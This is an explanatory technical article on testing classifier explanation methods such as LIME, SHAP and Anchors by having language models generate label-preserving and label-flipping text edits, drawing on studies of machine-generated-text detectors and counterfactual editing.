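# Using language models to generate label-preserving text perturbations for testing classifier explanations

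## Why testing an explanation requires edited documents

A text classifier assigns a document one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or human-written or machine-written for an essay. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a document got its label. Researchers have therefore developed explainers, which are methods for identifying the words behind a single decision. Explainers are sometimes wrong, and one way to catch their mistakes is to edit the document slightly, run the classifier and the explainer again, and compare the two explanations. If the label stays the same, the explanation should change little. If the label flips, the explanation should shift to the edited words. A language model can make the edit so that the document still reads like ordinary text.

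### Four ways to explain one decision

Before a classifier can process a document, software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. BERT, a language model from Google that underlies many classifiers, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) turned it into a classifier by adding one layer of weights on top. The layer computes a number for each label, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The label with the highest probability is the predicted label, which may differ from the true label, the one a careful human would give. Explainers mostly use the probabilities, because a small edit often shifts a probability without changing the predicted label.

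The simplest explainer, leave-one-out, deletes one word, runs the classifier again, and takes the fall in the label's probability as the word's importance score. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied this idea to film reviews, scoring each word by the relative change in the logarithm of the correct label's probability. Words like "greatest" and "worst" scored high. Some words scored negative because the classifier gave the correct label a higher probability without them. For example, "bonehead" scored −0.82 in a favourable review that mentioned "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". The method's weakness is that it tests words one at a time. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either would be enough for a positive label, deleting one of them changes little and both get low scores.

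LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate a large number of variants of the document, each with a random selection of words missing, and record the classifier's probability for every variant. They then fit a simple linear model that predicts this probability from which words are present. The fit minimises

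$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,[f(z)-g(z)]^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for variant $z$, $g(z)$ is the linear model's estimate, and $\pi(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the variant gets further from the original. The linear model may use only a limited number of words, and its coefficients are the importance scores. Because the deletions are random, two runs on the same document can give different explanations.

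SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes over a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the input, here words, as the players and the classifier's output as the payout. Start with no words, add them one at a time, and note how far each one moves the output. A word's score is its average effect over all possible orders. With $F$ for the set of words and $f(S)$ for the output when only the words in $S$ are known, the score of word $i$ is

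$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

Suppose a review consists of the two words "not bad", and the probability of a positive label is 0.5 with neither word, 0.4 with "not" alone, 0.1 with "bad" alone and 0.7 with both. Adding "not" changes the probability by −0.1 if it comes first and by +0.6 if it comes after "bad", so its SHAP score is the average, 0.25. The same calculation gives "bad" a score of −0.05. SHAP scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty text, which here is 0.20. Leave-one-out gives "not" 0.6 and "bad" 0.3, so "bad" has a positive score under this method but a negative one under SHAP. Exact SHAP scores take a lot of computation because every extra word doubles the number of subsets, so practical versions approximate them. They also need something to put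 in place of a missing word, because most classifiers cannot accept a document with unknown parts.

The inventors of LIME published Anchors in 2018. It returns a rule that the label will very probably stay the same as long as certain words stay in the document. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) describes the procedure that the standard software follows. For each candidate set of words, the program makes many copies of the document, keeps the candidate words, and gives every other word a one-half chance of being replaced by a meaningless placeholder. It estimates the set's precision as the share of copies that keep the label. The program then looks for the shortest set with a precision of at least 0.95, since short rules tend to cover more documents. For one favourable restaurant review, it chose "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97, and 12% of the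 reviews in the collection contained all four words. Anchors does not rank the words in a rule or score the words outside it.

### The missing answer key

In principle, people can easily test a classifier by labeling documents and counting its errors, but nobody can test an explainer this way. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) attribute this difficulty to the lack of a ground truth. Knowing the correct explanation would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which the explanation was supposed to reveal. When an explanation looks wrong, either the explainer or the classifier may be at fault.

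Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, and LIME attributed one of its decisions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The classifier had very likely learned to use "Posting", because the word occurred in 22% of the training posts and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was therefore probably not a failure of LIME, although it looks like one. Word counts rarely give such clear evidence of whether a strange explanation reflects the classifier or a mistake by the explanation method.

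Asking people to grade explanations does not help much either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier used, from plausibility, how convincing it is to a human. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, since anyone who understood the classifier well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with its help, even though none of the highlights would reflect what the classifier used. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested explanations with students and found that the students' ratings did not predict how well the explanations helped them foresee the classifier's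 output on an edited input.

Researchers can check whether explanations behave consistently. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many such checks assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. They also note that one good counterexample is enough to show that an explainer is unfaithful, but no practical number of passed checks can prove that it is faithful. The assumption itself may not hold, since a classifier could in principle reach the same label on two similar documents through different reasoning.

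Two properties of good explanations make this idea testable. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, includes both in its list of twelve. Continuity, applied to classifiers, means that similar documents with the same predicted label get similar explanations. Contrastivity means that similar documents with different predicted labels get suitably different explanations. Measuring either property requires at least two documents, and ordinary collections seldom contain two that differ by a word, so testers usually have to create the second one. Every continuity measure in the survey by Dembinsky and colleagues involves changing either the input or the model.

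A short film review shows what the tests expect.

| Version | Text | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful. | Positive |
| Label-preserving edit | The story is thin, but the acting is wonderful. | Positive |
| Label-flipping edit | The plot is thin, but the acting is dreadful. | Negative |

Suppose an explainer gives "wonderful" the highest score in the original and "thin" a negative score, because "thin" counts against a positive label. After the change from "plot" to "story", continuity requires that "wonderful" still score highest and "thin" still score negatively. Only words that appear in both versions are compared. After the flip, the scores refer to the negative label, so "thin" should now score positively, and contrastivity requires that "dreadful", the one new word, receive most of the weight. An explainer that always chose the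 first word would pass the continuity test and fail the contrastivity test. One that always chose the last word would pass both here, which is a good reason to use many documents and edit them in different places.

Faithfulness requires more than either property. If the classifier had learned to treat "but" as the sign of a positive review, a faithful explanation would rank "but" highest, however silly that looked. An explainer that named "wonderful" in both positive versions would satisfy continuity without being faithful.

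### Why crude edits fail

The simplest edit is to delete a word, but this can leave the text ungrammatical. Without "thin", the review reads "The plot is, but the acting is wonderful", which is unlike anything a classifier of film reviews normally meets in training. The classifier's output on such out-of-distribution text may reveal little about its normal behaviour. If the explanation then changes, nobody can tell whether the explainer is unstable or the classifier reacted to the damaged text. Replacing words with placeholders has the same problem. Lopardo and colleagues note that placeholders produce meaningless sentences, which can fool a classifier. The objection also applies to the explainers themselves, since all four usually work by running the classifier on text with missing words. The problem is milder with images, because one can change every pixel slightly. Text is discrete, which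 Jacovi and Goldberg cite as the reason tests of robustness to small changes are hard to apply to language.

Random replacement words keep the document at full length but can bias the classifier toward one label. This problem is clearest with detectors of machine-generated text, which label a document as human or machine. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, found that random words made documents look more human-written to the detectors, probably because the text became less coherent. (They distrust deletion here too, since an accidentally omitted word may be a genuine clue to a human author.) A human-written document with a few random words should keep its label, but a machine-written one tends to lose it. Schoenegger and colleagues judged it infeasible to find valid same-label variants of the machine-written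 documents this way in a reasonable number of attempts. Even a longer search would find variants only for machine-written documents whose labels are unusually hard to shift, and these are a poor sample for a test.

They instead used a generator, a language model separate from the classifier, to write the edited text. A generator's abilities depend on what its developers trained it to predict.

A masked language model learns to restore hidden words. To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in each passage and had the model predict them from the text on both sides. This training suits the model to infilling, which means filling the gaps left by words hidden in a document. BERT predicts one token for each hidden position, so whoever makes the edit must choose the length of the replacement in advance.

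T5, a span-filling model, removes that limit. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how it was trained. The training procedure drops 15% of the tokens, replaces each run of neighbouring dropped tokens with a single placeholder, and has the model write out the missing text. In the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", one placeholder stands for "for inviting" and another for "last". Since a placeholder does not show how many tokens are missing, T5 can fill a one-word gap with a phrase.

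Autoregressive models such as GPT predict each token from the tokens before it (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). OPT, for example, is a suite of openly released models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022). Because these models ignore any text to the right of the point where they are writing, they are naturally suited to writing a new ending for a document whose original ending has been cut off. Newer masked diffusion models train on passages with anywhere from none to all of the tokens hidden, so they can fill in whole texts as well as gaps (*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, 2026).

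### A study of detectors as the main example

Schoenegger and colleagues used both infilling and continuation to test explainers on detectors of machine-generated text. These detectors are a harder case than classifiers of film reviews because few people have an intuition about which words should matter.

The documents are answers to questions about finance, medicine and computer science, some written by people and some by ChatGPT, from a collection that Guo and colleagues published in 2023. Schoenegger and colleagues left out two of its sources because stray formatting revealed which texts were human. They kept answers of 50 to 150 words, long enough for all the detectors to work on, which left 1,016. Because explanations take a lot of computing time, they used only 305 of these, with the same balance of human and machine texts. The ChatGPT answers are early ones, so the detectors' accuracy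 on them doesn't show how well they would detect text from a 2026 model. This is less of a problem because the study tests the explainers.

The three detectors differ in accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained theirs on the same collection, and it labels 99% of the 305 documents correctly. An older detector by Solaiman and colleagues starts from the same base model but was trained on web pages and the output of GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT. It labels 92% correctly, even though it wasn't trained on this kind of text. DetectGPT, at 74%, needs no labelled examples. It compares the probability that a language model assigns to a document with the probabilities of slightly rewritten copies. Schoenegger and colleagues cut the number of copies from 100 to 5 because an explainer has to run the detector hundreds of times for each explanation. DetectGPT can also give different results for the same document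 on different runs, so some of the variation in its explanations may come from the detector rather than the explainer.

For LIME, the study used 1,000 variants per explanation, or 500 with DetectGPT, and displayed the ten most influential words. For SHAP, it used the Partition Explainer, which arranges the words in a tree of groups, divides the credit among the groups, and scores every word in the document. Both explainers replaced words with the detector's own mask token, since no way of altering the text had worked equally well for all three detectors. Anchors needed the most adjustment. With its default settings, it often failed to finish a document within an hour, so Schoenegger and colleagues had a small language model write its variants, changing at most 20% of the tokens. They also lowered the required precision to 0.75, which means a rule can fail on one variant in four and still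 count as valid.

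## Making a variant by filling in masked words

Testing continuity requires variants of a document that change a few words but keep its predicted label. Infilling suits this because it leaves the text on both sides of a gap unchanged and lets the generator use that text when writing the replacement. The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the positions to change.
2. Mask them by putting the generator's placeholder where the words were.
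3. Run the generator and sample a replacement for each gap from the probabilities it computes.
4. Discard the result if it repeats an earlier variant or if the generator has put the original words back.
5. Pass the candidate on for checking, which includes running the classifier to see whether the predicted label is unchanged. If the candidate fails, go back to step 3, or to step 1 if the gap yields nothing new.

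Write $x$ for the document, $M$ for the set of masked positions, $x_M$ for the words hidden there and $x_{\setminus M}$ for all the other words. Step 3 draws the replacement $\tilde{x}_M$ from

$$\tilde{x}_M \sim p(x_M \mid x_{\setminus M}),$$

which is the generator's probability for the masked words given all the others. A random replacement ignores $x_{\setminus M}$, and for that reason it usually damages the sentence. (An explanation method called input marginalization averages the classifier's output over all possible fills, weighted by this same probability, but a test needs only a few draws.) The formula doesn't contain the classifier or the label. A generator that fills the last gap in "the acting is ____" may write "superb" or "dreadful", and only step 5 separates the two.

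### One sentence from mask to variant

Suppose the classifier gives the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful" a 0.93 probability of being positive. The tester masks "plot", leaving "The ____ is thin, but the acting is wonderful". The numbers below are invented but follow a typical pattern.

| Word | Generator's probability | Probability after keeping the top four and removing "plot" |
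|---|---|---|
| plot | 0.40 | – |
| story | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| script | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| dialogue | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| air | 0.02 | – |
| all other words | 0.13 | – |

The most likely fill is often the hidden word itself, as it is here, so the tester has to exclude it or discard many draws. Top-$n$ sampling keeps only the $n$ most likely words. With $n=4$, it removes "air", which would have made a grammatical sentence but an odd film review. Excluding the hidden word leaves three words, whose probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so "story" gets 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56.

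Suppose the first draw is "script". The classifier gives "The script is thin, but the acting is wonderful" a probability of 0.91. The label is still positive and the sentence reads normally, so the tester accepts it. If the second draw is "script" again, step 4 discards it. If the third is "story", the tester has a second variant. After the tester draws "dialogue", no new words remain, so a tester who wants five variants from this gap needs a larger $n$.

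Temperature is the other common setting. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T=2$ the three words have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and at $T=0.5$ they have 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. A high temperature therefore produces different variants sooner, but more of them are strange. A low temperature gives the safest fills and many duplicates. If the check in step 5 is good, unusable words only waste computing time, so a tester can set the temperature fairly high.

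### Which words to hide, and how many

Masking a single word keeps the edit small and leaves little doubt about what caused any change in the explanation. But most words hardly affect the label, so replacing one at random often barely changes the classifier's output, which makes the test easy. Masking many words makes the test harder, but it also gives the generator less context, flips the label more often, and leaves fewer original words whose scores the tester can compare. BERT learned to fill gaps with only 15% of the tokens missing, so its fills may also get worse when half the document is masked.

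The tester can mask words at random or mask the words that the explainer ranks highest. Masking high-ranked words makes the test more demanding, since the classifier should react to changes in them if the ranking is right. But each explainer then gets its own set of variants, so a difference between LIME and SHAP may come from the variants rather than the explainers. It also removes the words whose scores would be most informative to compare. Choosing words at random avoids both problems.

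A compromise is to rank the positions without using any of the explainers under test. *GLARE* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) ranks every run of up to three tokens by how far the classifier's score falls when a mask replaces the run, then rewrites the top-ranked runs. This is close to leave-one-out, so it would be a poor choice for testing leave-one-out itself. *GLARE* looks for adversarial examples, which are small edits that make a classifier change its answer, so it makes sense to start with the most influential words. A continuity test has the opposite aim, and I would expect the same ranking to waste many attempts at label-preserving edits.

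### One token or a whole phrase

BERT can replace "plot" with "story", but it needs two placeholders to replace it with "love story". T5 can write either replacement from a single placeholder.

Each gap in T5's input has its own marker. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) describes the output as the hidden text in order, with markers between the pieces and a final marker at the end. A program splits the output at the markers and puts each piece into its gap.

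T5 will often fill a one-word gap with a phrase. According to *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023), the hidden runs in T5's training were three tokens long on average, so the model has learned that a marker usually stands for more than one token. Every word after the gap may therefore move to a new position, and a program has to match those words in the original with the same words in the variant before comparing scores.

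Chi and colleagues trained GPT-2 to fill gaps using the text on both sides. They compared a version that could only swap single tokens with one that could replace up to three tokens and lengthen or shorten the text by up to three. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, perplexity fell from 77.9 with single tokens to 60.2 with variable lengths, but the share of changed words rose from 6.2% to 18.8%. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences, perplexity fell from 72.9 to 55.6 and the share of changed words rose from 10.0% to 42.2%. The longer fills also introduced slightly more grammatical errors on both collections, despite their lower perplexity. An edit that changes 42% of the words is too large for a continuity test, however fluent it is. Filling a single gap with a short limit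 on the fill keeps most of the benefit of T5 and avoids such large edits.

### Filling several gaps

With more than one gap, the generator can fill them all at once or one after another. In parallel filling, a masked language model reads the document once and computes a separate set of probabilities for every gap. The program then draws each word independently, which amounts to sampling from

$$\prod_{i\in M} p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M}).$$

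Left-to-right filling draws the first word, writes it into the document, runs the model again for the second gap, and so on. If the gaps are at positions $i_1,\dots,i_k$, it samples from

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} p(x_{i_j} \mid x_{\setminus M},\, \tilde{x}_{i_1},\dots,\tilde{x}_{i_{j-1}}).$$

Whether the gaps are filled in parallel or left to right matters when the missing words depend on each other. Suppose the masked sentence is "The ____ is ____, but the acting is wonderful", and the only plausible completions are "budget" with "low" and "script" with "predictable", each with probability 0.5. Parallel filling gives each of the four words a probability of 0.5 in its gap, so a quarter of the variants read "The script is low" and another quarter "The budget is predictable". Left-to-right filling produces only the two sensible sentences, because it samples the second word conditional on the first.

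The software library alibi offers both parallel and left-to-right filling. Its sampler writes the variants for Anchors explanations, but a tester could use the same settings to make variants for a continuity test. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module* lists parallel filling as the default and describes the left-to-right method as computationally demanding. By default, the sampler hides each word with a probability of one half. To make 100 variants, parallel filling saves time by making ten masked copies of the document, running the language model on those ten, and drawing ten fills from each. Left-to-right filling makes 100 masked copies and runs the model again for each successive gap. If the document has 100 maskable words, each copy has about 50 gaps, so the model processes roughly 5,000 masked texts instead of ten.

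By default, the sampler also draws with equal probability from the 100 most likely words for each gap, so the temperature has no effect. In the film review, "story" and the hundredth word on the list would each have a 1% chance, although the generator may give "story" a probability hundreds of times higher. With half the words masked and each gap filled independently, many variants will be hardly more coherent than text with random words. For a test, it is better to draw words in proportion to the generator's probabilities, which requires changing one setting.

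That change makes step 4 more important. In Seldon's published source code, the sampler excludes punctuation and word fragments from the possible fills, but not the original word. Under the default, the original word comes back in at most about one gap in a hundred. With proportional sampling, "plot" would come back 40% of the time in the example above, and the program would still record it as changed. A tester using this code should therefore compare every variant with the original. Because fragments are excluded, the sampler can mask a rare word that the tokenizer splits into pieces but can never write one, so its variants tend toward common words.

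### The recipe in the detector study

Schoenegger and colleagues selected one token at random in each document and had t5-small, a version of T5 with 60.5 million parameters, replace it with any number of tokens, with T5's output limited to 150 tokens. They made five variants per document. When T5 did not produce five unique replacements, they replaced the token with a random one from the vocabulary. They then ran the detector on all five variants and discarded any whose predicted label differed from the original's.

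Most of these choices are sensible. Choosing positions at random favors none of the three explainers, and using a single gap means there is no filling order to choose. The documents have 50 to 150 words, so replacing one token normally leaves nearly all of the text available for comparison. However, filling the same gap five times tests only one place in the document. Using a different gap for each of the five fills would have tested more of the document with the same number of explanations.

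The fallback to random words is harder to defend because it brings back the incoherence that T5 was supposed to prevent, probably in the worst places. T5 is most likely to run out of different replacements where the surrounding text almost determines the word, as in "in addition ____ this", and nearly any random word there breaks the sentence. The label check doesn't reliably catch this damage. Random words make text look more human-written to these detectors, so a broken variant of a document labelled human will usually keep its label and enter the test. If its explanation differs from the original's, the test may count the difference against the explainer even when it comes from the detector's reaction to a broken sentence. Schoenegger and colleagues report only that T5 fell short "in some instances", so the size of the effect is unclear. Choosing a new position and starting again would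 have avoided the problem with little extra work.

### Asking an instructed model to fill the gaps

BERT and T5 fill gaps without instructions, while a chat model can also follow requests about the fill, such as keeping the label. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Polat and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to improve LIME. The method is itself an explainer, but it produces the kind of variant needed to test explainers.

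LIME-LLM starts, like LIME, with a random choice of words to hide. Where LIME would delete them, a language model fills the gaps, under two rules. Each mask yields exactly one variant, and every unmasked word must stay verbatim. The linear model can then relate a change in the classifier's output to a known set of replaced words. Half of the variants get "neutral" fills, for which the prompt requests fitting alternatives that keep the predicted label $y$. The other half get "boundary" fills, for which it requests words that push the document toward a different label $y'$. In symbols, the two draws are

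$$\tilde{x}_M \sim p(x_M \mid x_{\setminus M},\, y) \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde{x}_M \sim p(x_M \mid x_{\setminus M},\, y').$$

Boundary fills are meant to flip the label, but language models tended to write fluent replacements that preserved it, such as "poor" for "terrible" instead of "great". Mihaila and colleagues therefore prefer to mask words already considered important, such as strong sentiment words, and their prompt forbids replacing them with synonyms.

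For a continuity test, the neutral fills are the useful half. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x_M \mid x_{\setminus M},\, y) \propto p(x_M \mid x_{\setminus M})\; p(y \mid x_M, x_{\setminus M}),$$

so a request to keep the label makes the generator favour words that signal it. This should reduce the number of rejected variants, but it can also strengthen the evidence for the label. If the gap is in "the acting is ____", a generator that has to keep the review positive will prefer "superb" to "adequate", and the explanation may then change for a good reason. The label in the formula is also the label as the generator understands it. A classifier that relies on some odd cue may disagree, and the tester still has to run it on every variant. LIME-LLM also runs the classifier on every variant, but it doesn't have to reject the ones with an unwanted label, because its linear model can fit any probability.

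Mihaila and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 variants per document in response to a single prompt, far fewer than the 1,000 in the detector study's LIME setup. For a text of more than 20 words, 20 variants cannot determine every word's coefficient, so the fit needs a penalty term to determine the rest.

They compared five explainers on 150 short texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, 50 each from SST-2 (film reviews), HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). Highlights in each text marked the words that justify its label. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that an explainer scores a randomly chosen highlighted word as more important than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one. Random scoring would give 0.5. Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's gradients, while the other four explainers need only its outputs.

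| Explainer | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (Partition Explainer) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score in every column, but the scores measure agreement with human highlights, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms is plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a classifier reached the right label through a meaningless cue, as the newsgroup classifier did with "Posting", a faithful explanation would score badly. LIME-LLM may also have a built-in advantage, because it preferentially masks words that look important and requests a label flip when it does. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the choice of masks rather than from the classifier. Moreover, an earlier Claude model generated the highlights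 for SST-2 and CoLA, which human annotators then verified.

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's results to the broken text that deletion produces. But if broken text only made the scores noisy, they should be close to 0.5, and 0.255 is far below that. Something must have systematically pushed highlighted words toward the bottom of LIME's ranking. Until the cause is known, the reported 135% improvement over LIME on CoLA is weak evidence for the value of fluent variants. The comparison with SHAP, which also worked by removing words, is more informative. LIME-LLM leads SHAP by 0.152 on SST-2, 0.106 on HateXplain and 0.054 on CoLA. The lead shrinks when GPT-4.1 writes the fills. LIME-LLM then scored 0.578, 0.550 and 0.578, still above SHAP but below Integrated Gradients on SST-2 and HateXplain.

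### Why free paraphrase is a poor substitute

*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025), the remaining method in the table, gives the language model more freedom. The model writes new sentences in the neighbourhood of the original, which can include words that the original lacks, and the method uses the classifier to steer this process so that the sentences cover all the labels. LLiMe is designed to fix a gap in LIME, whose variants contain only words from the document and may all receive the same label.

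Mihaila and colleagues object that a paraphrase can change syntax, vocabulary and tone together, so nobody can tell which change affected the classifier's output. The low scores in the table are consistent with this, though they come from a competing team and again measure agreement with highlights. A more direct objection for testing explanations is that a paraphrase can leave a continuity test with almost no shared words to compare. For example, "Although there isn't much of a story, the cast is superb" is a good paraphrase of the film review, but the two share only "the" and "is".

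Paraphrasing was also slower and less reliable. On the 150 texts, LLiMe took 11 hours and 3,550 calls to a language model, while LIME-LLM with Claude took just under an hour and 150 calls. LLiMe also produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, compared with 4% of the CoLA sentences and none of the film reviews. Mihaila and colleagues suspect that the language model's safety filters blocked the toxic paraphrases. Anyone testing a toxicity classifier should expect some refusals from any instructed model and count them, because the remaining documents may be the milder ones.

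## Editing a document until its label flips

A contrastivity test needs two similar documents with different predicted labels. Ordinary infilling rarely produces such a pair, so the tester has to search for an edit that changes the label. One way is to rewrite more and more of the document's ending until the predicted label changes. Another is to give the generator a target label and look for the smallest set of gaps that, when filled, makes the classifier predict that label.

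### Rewriting the ending

Schoenegger and colleagues used continuation. Their program starts with a document and its predicted label and proceeds as follows.

1. Delete one token from the end of the document.
2. Have OPT-350m, one of the smallest OPT models, write a new ending for the text that remains.
3. Run the detector on the result. If the label has flipped, stop and keep the pair.
4. If it hasn't, generate another ending from the same beginning, up to five in total.
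5. If all five fail, delete one more token of the original and return to step 2.
6. Discard the pair if the edit changed more than half of the original document.

The program might start with the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful.", counting each word and punctuation mark as a token. It first deletes only the full stop, and the generator might continue with "and the music is lovely", which keeps the label positive. After five endings of this kind, the program also deletes "wonderful", so the generator has to complete "The plot is thin, but the acting is". The label stays positive if the generator writes "superb", but "dreadful" flips it and ends the search with two reviews that share their first nine tokens.

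Nothing steers OPT toward the other label, so the method depends on the number of attempts. If each new ending flips the label with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ endings does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.02$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10% after five attempts and about 70% after 60. The search can therefore flip even a fairly stable label, but the ending that flips it may be unusual.

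The program also accepts any flip, however narrow, so some pairs will contain a document that the detector scores close to its decision threshold. DetectGPT's results vary between runs, so some of its flips may be due to chance rather than the new ending. Running the detector a few more times on both documents would identify these chance flips.

### What the search costs

Suppose the label of a 100-token document flips after 12 deletions. The program generated five endings at each of the first 11 lengths and between one and five at the twelfth, for a total of at most 60. If the label never flips, the program can stop after 50 deletions and 250 endings, because any later flip would change more than half of the document.

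The detector has to process every ending too. DetectGPT takes about 0.9 seconds per document in this study, so 60 endings add 54 seconds and 250 add just under four minutes. That is still less than the roughly 415 seconds LIME needs for a single DetectGPT explanation. Deleting four tokens at a time would reduce the maximum from 250 endings to 60, but the edit could then be up to three tokens larger than necessary.

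### Flips in one direction are easier

The number of usable pairs differed greatly between detectors and between directions.

| Detector | Human to machine | Machine to human | Total from 305 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 9 | 153 | 162 |
| Solaiman and colleagues | 142 | 148 | 290 |
| DetectGPT | 80 | 199 | 279 |

For the detector by Guo and colleagues, continuation flipped labels almost only from machine to human. Since 153 documents flipped in that direction, at most 152 can have started with the human label. The detectors' yields and accuracies together imply that at least about 110 did, so the procedure flipped only 6% to 8% of the documents that this detector had labeled human.

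The choice of generator probably explains much of this. Guo and colleagues trained their detector to recognise ChatGPT, and OPT-350m doesn't write like ChatGPT. Its endings are likely to be less coherent, which makes a text look more human to these detectors. Solaiman and colleagues trained their detector on output from GPT-2, which is much closer to OPT-350m, and that detector's pairs are almost evenly split. If this explanation is right, a generator that writes more like ChatGPT should produce more human-to-machine pairs for the first detector. For now, results for that detector are mostly about machine-to-human flips. It has only nine pairs in the other direction, so a single pair shifts the success rate there by 11 percentage points.

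In most of the machine-to-human pairs, ChatGPT wrote the beginning and OPT wrote the new ending, so the edited document's true label is still "machine" and the detector is wrong to label it human. Schoenegger and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for contrastivity, because the test only requires that the edit caused the detector to change its label. That seems right, since explanations of mistaken decisions should be faithful too.

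### When the opening decides the label

Continuation works poorly on documents whose first words largely determine the label. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of texts that open with a greeting like "Hi!". In a 100-token answer, the greeting remains after all 50 permitted deletions. If the detector treats it as near-proof of a human author, no new ending will flip the label, and the document drops out of the test. The remaining documents are then a weak test of whether an explainer can recognise a decisive opening. This may explain some of the missing human-to-machine pairs.

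The method also rewrites more text than necessary when the important word is in the middle. OPT uses only the text to the left of the cut, so it cannot replace one word and leave the following sentences unchanged. To change the 60th token of a 100-token document, the program must delete and rewrite 41 tokens. To change the 40th, it must rewrite 61, which is over the limit. Infilling could make either change by replacing a single token. Because every edit is at the end, an explainer that tends to favour late words may also score better than it should.

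### Training a generator to aim for a label

Infilling can change any part of a document, but something must steer the generator toward words that flip the label. LIME-LLM uses the prompt to do this for its boundary fills. Before chat models were good enough for this, researchers trained a generator to associate labels with words.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, used T5 to edit documents until the classifier's label flipped. They meant the edit to explain the classifier's prediction by showing what would have to be different for it to predict another label. Much of the literature calls such edits counterfactuals. They can also supply the pairs for a contrastivity test.

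MiCE first trains T5 on documents from the classifier's training set. For each document, a program hides between 20% and 55% of the tokens, writes the document's label in front, and has T5 restore the hidden text. The program hides the tokens to which the classifier reacts most strongly. If $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ inside the classifier, and $s_y$ is the classifier's score for label $y$ before the softmax, the strength of the reaction is

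$$g_i=\left\lVert \frac{\partial s_y}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert_1,$$

which adds up how fast the score changes as each of those numbers changes. T5 therefore practises mainly on words that matter for the label, and learns that a gap in a "positive" review tends to contain words like "wonderful". The label can be the true one or the one the classifier predicted, so this step works without human labels.

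To make an edit, the program writes the opposite label in front of the text and searches for the smallest mask that flips the classifier's label. It begins by hiding 27.5% of the tokens, halfway between 0% and 55%, and has T5 write 15 versions. The next mask covers 13.75% if any version flips the label and 41.25% if none does. Four steps narrow the range to about 3.4 percentage points, or eight tokens in a review of 230. If no version has flipped the label by then, the program keeps the three that came closest and starts another round from each, up to a maximum of three rounds.

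The method found an edit that flipped the label for 100% of 5,000 film reviews, after rounding. On average, the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced was 17.3% of the original length. For newsgroup posts, the method succeeded 99.2% of the time, with an average edit of 26.1%. Multiple-choice reading questions were harder, with a success rate of 91.5% and an average edit of 33.1%.

The search accounts for most of the flips. When Ross and colleagues removed the labels from both the training and the editing, MiCE still flipped the label on 99.4% of the film reviews, but it changed 36.9% of the words. With random masks, it flipped 100% and changed 25.7% of the words on average. Training with labels and choosing the masks by gradient mainly make the edits smaller.

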